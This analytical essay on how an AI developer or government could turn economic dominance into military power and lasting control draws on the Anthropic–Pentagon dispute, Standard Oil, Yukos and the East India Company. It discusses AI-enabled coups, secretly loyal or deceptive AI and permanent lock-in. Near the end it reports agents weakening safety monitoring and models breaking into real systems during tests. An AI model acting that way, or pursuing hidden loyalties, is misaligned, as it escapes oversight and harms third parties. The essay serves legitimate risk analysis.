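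The threat alone led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company expected to lose several billion dollars of 2026 revenue if the orders stood. The government's most powerful instrument was the ban on business with contractors, but Lin suspended it after four weeks and later ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose it. Anthropic survived partly because officials obeyed a judge, and a government that did not would have been far more dangerous to it.

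The government could punish Anthropic and replace it, but it still did not get the company to drop either restriction. Officials also remained interested in a product that had no close substitute at the time. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, which Anthropic was withholding from the public, while government lawyers were defending the claim that Anthropic was a security risk.

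A procurement ban on a company with no close rival would mostly hurt the government, which would have no equivalent AI to move to. Hegseth's two threats suit different situations, though they may have looked contradictory because one treated Anthropic as dangerous and the other as essential. A government can ban a supplier if it has a replacement, and otherwise has to compel or seize it. Hegseth never carried out the second threat, so the dispute provides no evidence about whether compulsion works.

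The case also does not show what a company could gain by threatening to withdraw its AI, because Anthropic offered to help the department leave. The department had working copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, whereas a company that ran its models only in its own data centres could stop service immediately. Even a customer with its own copy needs new versions, as the appeals court recognised when it said the department could not use AI "trapped in amber". If AI software doubles in effectiveness every six months, a year-old copy is only a quarter as effective as the newest. The faster AI improves, the more a company can gain by withholding updates.

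### Standard Oil and Yukos

Standard Oil refined about 90 per cent of American oil around 1880. Congress passed the Sherman Act against monopolies in 1890, and Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave the trust that held the group together in 1892. The owners reorganised the business in New Jersey, where the law was more permissive. The federal government did not sue until November 1906, and it won in the Supreme Court in May 1911. By then, new oil fields and competitors had reduced the company's share of refining to about two-thirds.

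The court's ruling split Standard Oil into 34 companies, and every shareholder got a proportional stake in each. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of the original company, now owned about a quarter of each successor. Their shares rose sharply, and Ron Chernow's biography *Titan* (1998) puts his fortune at about $300 million in 1911 and $900 million in 1913. The successors at first had the same owners and mostly kept to separate territories, so competition between them developed slowly. The government ended a single management's control of the industry, but only 21 years after the Sherman Act, and the breakup made the owners richer.

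The Russian state acted much faster against Yukos, which produced about a fifth of the country's oil. Its head, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was Russia's richest man. He funded opposition parties and was negotiating to sell a large stake to an American oil company. Armed police arrested him in October 2003. The tax authorities then demanded payments that eventually exceeded $27 billion, and froze the company's assets, which made it hard for Yukos to pay. In December 2004, 14 months after the arrest, the state auctioned Yukos's main production company to an unknown bidder for about $9 billion. Rosneft, the state oil company, bought the bidder within days.

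Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014, an international tribunal in The Hague concluded that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. It awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders $50 billion, which Russia did not pay. Khodorkovsky's money, political allies and talks with foreign companies had not protected him, and the talks may have hastened the attack.

The two cases suggest that a state can defeat a very rich company, but both companies owned things the state knew how to run. Rosneft could pump oil from Yukos's wells with the same workers and equipment, and customers did not need Khodorkovsky. Neither company could improve its product so quickly that last year's version lost most of its value. The American government was slow partly because it followed legal procedures that protect other companies too. Developers in a country with strong courts might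 therefore have more time than Yukos had, and if they had as long as Standard Oil's 21 years, that would be plenty.

### Whether a government would act in time

A government may depend on a company too much to risk a confrontation. The Defense Department avoided this by moving to several suppliers, and any government can do the same while the leading models are close in capability. It can also insist on keeping its own copies of the models it uses. These precautions lose much of their value if one company pulls far ahead, and by then it may be too late to develop an alternative.

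Congress has been slow so far, and none of the three proposals under discussion in early December 2026 is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three, which would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. But a developer trying to gain power might keep its best system in-house, where a rule about releases might not apply.

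The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, addresses the problem more directly. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. AI software would become eight times as effective in that time if its effectiveness doubled every six months. Davidson's scenario of a company racing to outgrow the world lasts only nine months.

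Amodei proposed similar powers in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training, although he opposes a general pause. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In early December, the best open-weight model trailed the leaders by about that long, 93 days. If only the leader had to wait, the closest followers could almost catch up, which would make it harder for one company to extend its lead. But the best open-weight model is Chinese, so the rule could reduce the American lead over China unless Chinese developers also had to wait.

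Companies could use their influence to stop or shape such laws. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Strict rules can keep out smaller competitors, but the rules in Amodei's plan would also give the government new powers over Anthropic. Companies may also gain influence through contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes military contract records for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that suggest a very close relationship. That relationship did not prevent an attempt to ban Anthropic from the whole government.

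Officials can't respond to a system they don't know exists. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

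These assessors make it harder for either company to hide a much stronger system. They would be most useful if they could see how much compute the company was using internally and for what, since a large unexplained share might be the first sign of a private project. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority to be there, these assessors depend on the companies' agreement. A company that wanted to conceal something could narrow their scope or end the arrangement, although either step would be a warning. The assessors also can't order a company to stop and can only inform people who might.

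A threatened company could try to move abroad. It could copy a model's parameters to another country in hours, and some of its staff might follow. But its data centres would stay behind, and American export controls could keep the company from getting advanced chips elsewhere. OpenAI's planned data centre in Abu Dhabi, for example, depends on American chips that need export licences. A company that did move would be subject to its new host government, which might have weaker courts and fewer reasons to respect its property.

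A developer may do better by winning allies within its own government. The NSA's reported interest in Mythos suggests that different agencies can want different things from the same company, and a developer whose AI was essential to the intelligence services or the Treasury might persuade them to oppose action against it. A foreign government could also offer protection in exchange for access. But each ally would want something in return and would gain influence over the company. The result might be the kind of public-private partnership that Carvalho expects.

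### Who holds the power after a seizure

When the Russian state took Yukos apart, its oil fields went to Rosneft, whose chairman, Igor Sechin, was one of President Putin's closest aides. A government that seized a dominant AI developer would similarly gain control of its AI workforce, on top of the army, police and courts it already had. It would no longer need a company's permission to use the AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If AI could also do the work of officials and soldiers, fewer people would be able to refuse the government's orders.

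A break-up would spread the power more widely, and it could work better for AI than it did for oil, because a court can give every successor a full copy of the same model, while a refinery can go to only one. The chips would still have to be divided, but if each new company got enough compute, they could compete from the first day. They would need different owners as well as different managers, or they might cooperate as Standard Oil's successors did. A government that wanted the AI for itself would have little reason to choose a break-up.

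## Turning economic strength into military force

Economic dominance becomes military power only when someone turns the money into weapons and organisations that can use them. A dominant state could arm itself, a company could build its own forces, or the people who supply or command a military's AI could take control of existing forces. A state could most easily turn its wealth into military force, but nuclear-armed rivals could resist it and might strike before it finished. A company building a private army is much less plausible. Taking over existing forces requires the least wealth, so it could happen even if no developer outgrew its rivals economically.

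### From revenue to an army

SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks military spending, reports that the United States spent $954 billion on its armed forces in 2025, out of a world total of $2,887 billion. The table compares these figures with Anthropic's revenue and with the rents from the earlier example, in which AI does half of the world's white-collar work.

| Yearly amount | $ billion | Share of US military spending |
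|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate | 68 | 7% |
| China's military spending (estimate) | 336 | 35% |
| Rent of a developer with an equally good rival | up to 600 | 63% |
| US military spending | 954 | 100% |
| World military spending | 2,887 | 303% |
| Rent of a developer with a monopoly | up to 9,000 | 943% |

Anthropic takes in about as much as France spends on its armed forces, but its costs already use up all of that revenue. A monopolist could outspend every military in the world three times over. But a government could freeze its bank accounts and investments, and existing militaries already have ships, bases, warheads and trained people from decades of spending.

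Converting an economy to war also takes time. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Ford started work on its Willow Run bomber factory in spring 1941, but the factory did not reach its target of a bomber an hour until 1944. It took that long even though Ford was one of the most experienced manufacturers in the world and the government was paying for the factory and wanted it to succeed.

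A military then has to learn to use what it buys. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior American security officials, who often named this as the deciding factor. One of them, Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. AI soldiers could shorten training, because every copy would have what the first one learned. But the military would still have to test them with real equipment and fit them into a chain of command.

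### What a dominant state could buy

A state already has an army, legal authority and tax revenue, so it mainly needs economic growth. If its economy were ten times as large as a rival's, and the rival spent 10 per cent of its output on defence, the state could match that budget with 1 per cent of its own output.

A larger military budget doesn't guarantee victory. SIPRI estimates that Russia's military spending in 2025 was more than twice Ukraine's, but took only 7.5 per cent of its output, compared with 40 per cent for Ukraine. Russia had still not won after almost four years of full-scale war, partly because Ukraine received foreign military aid, which SIPRI counts in the donors' budgets.

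Better technology might matter more than a larger budget. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The last of the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines the United States plans to build would not yet have made its first deployment, and it might already be easy to find. They acknowledge that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. Even if AI did all the thinking, sea trials would still take time and could limit how fast the field advances.

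### Why a rival might strike first

A follower that expects to lose any future war has a reason to fight now. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why two sides may fight even if they know each other's strength. War destroys things they could have shared, so both would always prefer some division to fighting. But no court can make a state keep its promises, and a state that grows stronger may break a promise it made when it was weaker.

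Suppose the present is worth 1 to whoever controls everything, the future is worth 10, and a war destroys a fifth of whatever is left. If the follower fights now at even odds, it can expect

0.5 × 0.8 × 11 = 4.4

If it waits until its odds have fallen to one in ten and then fights, it gets at most

1 + (0.1 × 0.8 × 10) = 1.8

The leader could offer better terms to avoid that later war, but nobody would believe a promise to accept less than 7.2, which is what it could by then expect from fighting (0.9 × 0.8 × 10). That leaves the follower at most 2.8 of the future's 10. Even if the leader also gave it everything in the present, waiting would be worth only 3.8, so the follower does better by attacking now. An even split without a war would have given each side 5.5.

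Whether war follows depends on the size and speed of the shift. If the follower's odds fell only to one in five, waiting could be worth up to 4.6, and the two sides could reach a bargain. Under Powell's general condition, war follows when one side's prospects in a war improve by more than peace would save. In the original example, the leader's prospects improve by 2.8, from 4.4 to 7.2, while peace saves only 2.2.

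Ordinary growth rarely shifts the odds this quickly, but an economy that doubled every year or two could. Pruet and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. A country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but much more if a small lead could suddenly become decisive. That country would have to recognise the danger in time, and it might also attack because of a danger that wasn't real.

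Powell describes another reason for war that fits a race between economies. A state that has to keep buying weapons for as long as a threat lasts may decide that one war would cost less. If the leader's economy kept pulling ahead, the follower would have to spend a growing share of its output to deter the leader from attacking.

### Sabotage as deterrence

A follower might try to stop the leader's AI project without starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would start with covert interference and cyberattacks, and would physically attack data centres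 only as a last resort. If each side expected to lose any project that came close to superintelligence, neither would start one.

States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. But in these cases the attackers were either much stronger than the target or already at war with it. A follower that threatened the United States would be in a weaker position.

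Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A rival may not be able to tell how advanced a project is, and the project's owner can rebuild a damaged data centre. The threat of sabotage may also not be believable. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer to risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation.

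Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these critics wrongly judge sabotage by the standard of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, but sabotage would come before the rival's project succeeded, and it could work even if nobody knew who was responsible. They propose that states draw the line at handing AI research over to a large number of AI systems that work without people. They expect such a project to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

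Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a harder objection to answer, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to a threat of sabotage is certain to lose its AI programme, while a state that ignores the threat loses it only if the sabotage works, so the threat alone gives a state little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that rivals could keep escalating, and that protecting a project from attack would be expensive and slow it down. Their response is a good argument that sabotage could delay a leader, but a weaker argument that it would deter a leader from trying.

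The threat also works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Frelinger and Mueller nevertheless recommend making the AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict and partly to avoid disrupting American progress.

Sabotage is better suited to stopping one AI project than a whole economy's growth. A training run may depend on a few data centres, but an industrial expansion would involve thousands of mines, factories and power stations, and no single new factory would be an obvious reason to attack. The follower would probably have to act early, while the leader's advantage was still mostly in AI.

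### Whether nuclear weapons protect a poorer state

A state with nuclear weapons can resist a much richer one, because it can make a war disastrous for its opponent without winning it. By SIPRI's figures, NATO members spent more than eight times as much on their militaries as Russia did in 2025. They have still avoided fighting Russia directly over Ukraine, and Russia's nuclear weapons are a major reason.

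They also weaken a follower's reason to strike first. Suppose that war in the earlier example would destroy nine-tenths of everything instead of a fifth. Attacking now would be worth 0.55 to the follower, while waiting would be worth 1.1 even in the worst case, where the follower later fights with a one-in-ten chance of winning.

A leader with much better technology might try to destroy or intercept a rival's weapons, but it would have to succeed almost perfectly. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all 200 is only 13 per cent. If the chance of stopping each warhead is 99.9 per cent, the chance of stopping them all is 82 per cent, which leaves almost a one-in-five chance of losing at least one city.

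The chances may not be independent, though. A new detection method could expose all of a rival's submarines at once, and a cyberattack on its command system might stop every launch. Wildeford and Delaney think rivals could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible deterrent, while Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that alone had superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. A follower that feared losing its deterrent could build more warheads or prepare to launch them sooner, which would make an accidental war more likely.

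Even a secure nuclear force protects only what a state would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. It can deter an invasion, but it can't stop the leader from growing faster, cutting off trade or claiming resources in space. If the follower threatened nuclear war over any of these, the leader might not believe it, because carrying out the threat would probably destroy the follower too. A nuclear-armed follower could therefore keep its independence while losing most of its influence over the rest of the world.

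### Why rulers need other people

Nuclear weapons offer little protection against someone who seizes power inside the country that owns them. The main protection against that has been that rulers need people who could refuse to cooperate, and AI workforces could remove that need. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even a dictator needs soldiers willing to fight and officials willing to carry out policy, but AI systems that did their work could all obey one person. Strikes against a coup might also fail, because AI could replace the strikers.

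A refusal can matter even if someone else obeys. In 1973 the American attorney general and then his deputy refused President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry and helped turn Congress against Nixon, who resigned the following year. If AI that followed every instruction had held those jobs, there would have been no refusals to alert the public.

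Partial automation would leave some of this protection in place. If an army of robots needed human mechanics, its commander would still need them to cooperate. But a commander who needed fewer people could choose them more carefully or pay each of them more.

### A company with its own forces

A private army would currently take so many people and so much time to build that a government would notice and stop it long before it became a threat. Davidson and colleagues think full automation could make the work faster and easier to hide. They still consider it risky for a chief executive to build weapons in secret from the start, and think it more likely that a company with a near monopoly on advanced AI would openly build a vast civilian industry, then switch it to making weapons if the government challenged the company.

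The company would first need something close to economic dominance. It would then have to convert its factories to make weapons before the government could cut off their power or arrest its managers. Automated factories might convert much faster than Willow Run did, but the company would be using new weapons against a military whose weapons already worked. The more industry the company built, the more reason the government would have to act early.

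### The East India Company

The English East India Company built an army and an empire from a trading business. From 1600 it had a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia, and later charters let it raise troops and make war. In the 1680s it fought the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and lost. It had to ask for the emperor's pardon and pay a fine before it could resume trading.

The company did better once the empire began to break up into rival states after 1707. In 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 of its troops against the ruler of Bengal, whose army was more than ten times as large. Clive had made a secret agreement with one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, and leading bankers supported the plot. Much of the opposing army did not fight at the Battle of Plassey, and the company made Mir Jafar the new ruler.

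After another victory, in 1765, the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, where perhaps 20 million people lived. Their taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more territory for the company to tax. William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) puts the company's army at about 200,000 men by 1803. Trade gave the company fortified ports, credit and local allies, but it paid for most of its later expansion with taxes collected in India rather than with trading profits.

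Few companies have had conditions as favourable as the East India Company's. Its opponents were divided, and it had legal permission to keep an army. Its territory was months from London by sea, so British ministers could not supervise it closely. The British navy and army helped it conquer foreigners, and it never had to defeat its own government. A modern AI developer might find similar conditions in a weak foreign country if its home government supported it, but not in the United States or China.

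The British government gradually took control of the company. The company ran short of money in 1772 and asked for a loan, and Parliament began to regulate its rule in India by law the next year. A law of 1784 put a government board in charge of the company's political and military policy. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether under a law of 1833. In 1857 much of the company's army in northern India mutinied. British forces and Indian troops who stayed loyal suppressed the rebellion, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown.

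The East India Company remained subject to the state that had chartered it, but Parliament didn't remove it from power until a century after the Battle of Plassey. This didn't free the people it had ruled, because Britain governed them directly until 1947. The Indian mutiny of 1857 showed how much the company depended on its Indian soldiers, who far outnumbered its British ones. A company with AI soldiers might not face the same risk of mutiny.

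### Taking over forces that already exist

Someone who controlled a military's AI systems would not need to build an army. Davidson and colleagues describe several ways someone might gain that control. A head of state could insist that military AI obey the president personally, even when an order was illegal. An executive at an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to that executive before the military bought them. Or a small group with far better hacking abilities than anyone else could break into the systems once the military was using them.

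The executive's route becomes more plausible as AI takes over AI development. If one generation of AI systems secretly served the executive, it could build the same loyalty into the next, and few people would be able to notice. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, researchers could already train AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to detect. A developer far ahead of everyone else would be harder to check, because outside auditors would have weaker AI than the developer.

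A coup-maker might need only part of the military. Davidson and colleagues note that 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s and that only ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. But small forces succeed when no one else intervenes, and in Gabon French troops restored the president within days. Soldiers in an established democracy would be less likely to accept a coup, so a small group of AI systems might not be enough. A coup-maker who could also disable the other AI systems, or convince officers that the coup had already succeeded, would have a better chance.

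Access to the military matters more than wealth in a coup. A president or general is already in the chain of command, and a developer could supply a military without dominating the economy. Economic success would still help, because a developer whose AI was much better than anyone else's could become the military's only supplier. If the AI systems had hidden aims, however, they might help carry out the coup and then take power from its leader.

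### Safeguards and who could remove them

Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that militaries buy AI from several independent suppliers. They say AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into AI. They want developers to record how their own staff use AI, have several people review the code that goes into each model, and protect their models even from senior executives. They also want developers to share their most useful systems widely enough that no small group has far better AI than the people meant to supervise that group.

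Auditors would need to do more than question a model. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model did not. Developers might resist giving outsiders that access, because training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets.

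Some of these rules would be hard to write. Two officials may each claim legal authority during a constitutional crisis, and an AI soldier might be unable to determine which one to obey. It might also have only the information its commander gave it. A system that relied too readily on its commander could help in a coup, but making it too ready to refuse orders could cause it to fail in a real war.

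A leader who wanted power could also try to remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that some leaders would attempt a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity, and that some safeguards would be hard for one leader to remove. Other powerful people could resist losing their oversight of AI, and a government can't change a contract without the supplier's agreement. But the Pentagon replaced Anthropic rather than accept its two restrictions. Contract terms offer little protection if another company will supply similar AI without them.

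In the same dispute, the Pentagon feared that a future Claude might refuse military orders, and other militaries may also resist AI that could do so. A developer that alone decides which orders its AI will refuse gains some control over the army, but if the commander alone decides, the AI might obey an order to help in a coup. The legislature could instead set the rules and require several suppliers to follow them, with independent auditors checking the results. A government couldn't then escape the rules by changing suppliers, although a leader with enough support in the legislature could still repeal them.

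## Whether control gained this way would last

Nobody has ever kept control of a large part of the world permanently. Advanced AI could remove several of the usual reasons such control ends, so an already dominant developer or state might stay in power much longer than any past empire. But it would depend on its AI workforce for almost everything, and in 2026 the leading developers could not reliably keep their own agents within their instructions.

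### Five threats

Stable control has to survive outside rivals, the governed population, insiders, succession and the AI workforce itself. The first four have ended many governments. The Allies conquered Nazi Germany, and mass protests brought down East Germany's rulers in 1989. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from the Soviet leadership in 1964. Oliver Cromwell's son Richard lost power in England less than nine months after inheriting it.

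No ruler has yet had an AI workforce, but some have relied on soldiers they owned. Al-Salih Ayyub, a thirteenth-century sultan of Egypt, built his army around Mamluks, slave soldiers whom he trusted more than free troops. Soon after he died, they killed his son and heir, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years.

Insiders have been the greatest danger to dictators. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign interventions 16. Replacing the generals and ministers who carry out coups with loyal AI might therefore protect a ruler more than any improvement in policing the public. But Svolik counted leaders, and a regime often survives its leader's removal. The Communist Party ruled the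 Soviet Union for 27 years after Khrushchev fell.

### How small risks add up

If the chance of losing control in any one year is p, the chance of keeping it for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, so even a small yearly risk makes losing control likely over a long enough period.

| Yearly chance of losing control | Chance of keeping it for 10 years | For 100 years | For 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
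| 0.2% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Suppose each of the five threats carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, or about 1 per cent in total. A regime that completely eliminated four would still have only a 14 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, so to be likely to last that long it would have to deal with all five.

Nobody knows what a regime's yearly risk of losing power would be, and this uncertainty makes very long rule more likely than the average risk would suggest. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The regime would have about a 45 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, because it would have about a 90 per cent chance at the lower risk and almost none at the higher. Using the average risk of about 0.5 per cent would instead give a chance of less than 1 per cent. A forecast for the next thousand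 years therefore depends mostly on how likely AI is to make the risk very small.

### Why AI could make control last

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that such control could last. By "lock-in" they mean passing a point after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a complex set of goals almost perfectly and to build institutions that competently pursued those goals for millions of years or more.

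Human institutions change partly because each generation reinterprets what the last one wanted. A trained AI is a computer file, so its owner can keep identical copies in many places and use any of them to repair a damaged one. An institution's AI staff would not age or retire. Finnveden and his colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military power already supports the institution, so their argument covers only whether dominance could last, not whether anyone is likely to achieve it.

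In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes how a dominant power might preserve a constitution. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and make every military and police AI answer to that AGI. As the AIs in use learned and changed, the regime would reload the original AGI to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

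These methods could reduce the older threats too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could search vast amounts of data for dissenters, and that a regime could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters much more easily than from human ones. MacAskill also expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. A regime that designed such systems to approve of its rule would not need to spy on them. Succession might stop being a problem if rulers could avoid ageing or train an AI to imitate them closely.

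A single world power would also have no outside rivals. Rose Hadshar told Qureshi that competition helped end both Nazi Germany, which other countries conquered, and the Soviet Union, which they outperformed. Without other powers, nobody could invade a bad regime or show its people a better way to live. Lasting control may not require world domination, though. Several powers could have AI enforce a permanent division of resources between them, although Hadshar is unsure whether this will be technically possible. MacAskill adds that if defence became much easier than attack, each power could hold what it had. This would matter most if they had already divided up resources in space.

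A regime would not need all of this technology on its first day. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably stay in power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses the 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10 per cent in every period, and each period is twice as long as the last, the regime has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but it will still fall eventually. If the risk per period also halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

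### Drift, mistakes and surprises

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*. He wrote that before Finnveden and his colleagues published their longer argument, but some of the doubts remain.

One objection is that goals may drift. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. He notes that software doesn't die either, but it also changes and eventually stops working well. A stored file does not change by itself, so Hanson's objection is weak against the original AGI. It is stronger against the systems that do the daily work, because they have to keep learning.

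Current AI agents drift from their goals. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) measured how well agents kept to a goal over more than 100,000 tokens while other pressures pushed them away from it. All of them drifted more when they had to adapt over long periods under such pressure. These tests are short compared with the life of a government, since GPT-5 could use 100,000 tokens on an hour's worth of programming.

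Newer agents resist this pressure better but can pick up drift from other agents. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) had agents maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to the goal, even under pressure. But when they continued from the records of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift instead of correcting it. MacAskill's plan has a similar weakness. A freshly loaded original would have no information about events since its training, so it would have to rely on what it got from the systems it was supposed to check.

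Preserving a constitution perfectly would also preserve its mistakes. Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and people later learn to make digital copies of themselves. Giving each copy a vote would let the richest person win every election, but giving copies no votes might exclude most of the population. The constitution's drafters could let the AGI change the rules in such cases, but then it might also change things they had wanted to keep.

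The people in control may also turn against each other. To show how a dictatorship could last, MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But each copy would have Stalin's ambition and his suspicion of colleagues. AI that enforced an agreement between the rulers might prevent a split, but each ruler would have to verify that none of the others had tampered with the AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that such an agreement could also bind the parties even after all of them regretted it.

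New technology has often upset established powers. MacAskill expects this to stop once there is little left to discover. But an intelligence explosion would first cause many such upsets within a few years, so technology would threaten a new regime most just as it was trying to establish itself. A regime without rivals could restrict research, but one that still had a nuclear-armed competitor might fall behind if it did. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

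Drift and mistakes threaten a regime's original goals more than its hold on power. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949, even though it has replaced much of Mao's economic system with markets. A dominant developer could likewise keep control after abandoning its founders' goals, so the change might be little comfort to the people living under it. By contrast, MacAskill notes that the values in the American constitution have lasted more than 250 years in modified form, although control of the government has changed hands many times.

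### The United States from 1945 to 1949

The United States came out of the Second World War with perhaps a third of world output and about half of world manufacturing. It was also the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The United States gained allies, overseas bases and the world's main currency, but not lasting control. The Soviet Union took over most of eastern Europe, and Communists won the civil war in China.

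One explanation is that American leaders did not want to conquer the world. In 1946 they offered to give up their nuclear weapons once an international authority could prevent anyone else from building them, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. From 1948 they gave western Europe about $13 billion to rebuild, which helped countries that would later compete with American industry. In 1950 President Truman publicly called preventive war "the weapon of dictators".

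Trying would also have been very expensive. The US armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and military spending fell by almost 90 per cent between 1945 and 1948. Voters and soldiers both wanted this. In January 1946 thousands of soldiers demonstrated in Manila because the army was not sending them home fast enough.

The United States might not have been able to force the Soviet Union to surrender even while it alone had atomic bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg reports in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that the United States had only 13 bombs in July 1947 and 50 a year later. None was ready for use, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In May 1949 an American military committee studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to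 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

The United States lost its nuclear monopoly soon after its arsenal became substantial. American intelligence had thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but spies had given the Soviet Union the American design. A developer or country with a lead in AI could overestimate how long that lead will last in the same way.

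AI could weaken two of the three explanations. AI soldiers would not demonstrate to go home, which would make a long occupation easier to sustain, and automated factories might produce enough weapons before the lead ran out. But neither would make a government want to conquer anyone. The case is therefore weak evidence that a far more capable leader would fail. It is better evidence that a leader might not try, though that depends on who is leading. A few people who no longer needed soldiers or voters might be more willing to try than Truman was.

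### How reliable the AI workforce is

A developer could keep this power only while its AI systems obeyed it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced tighter limits on network access and permissions in its research systems, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

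Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

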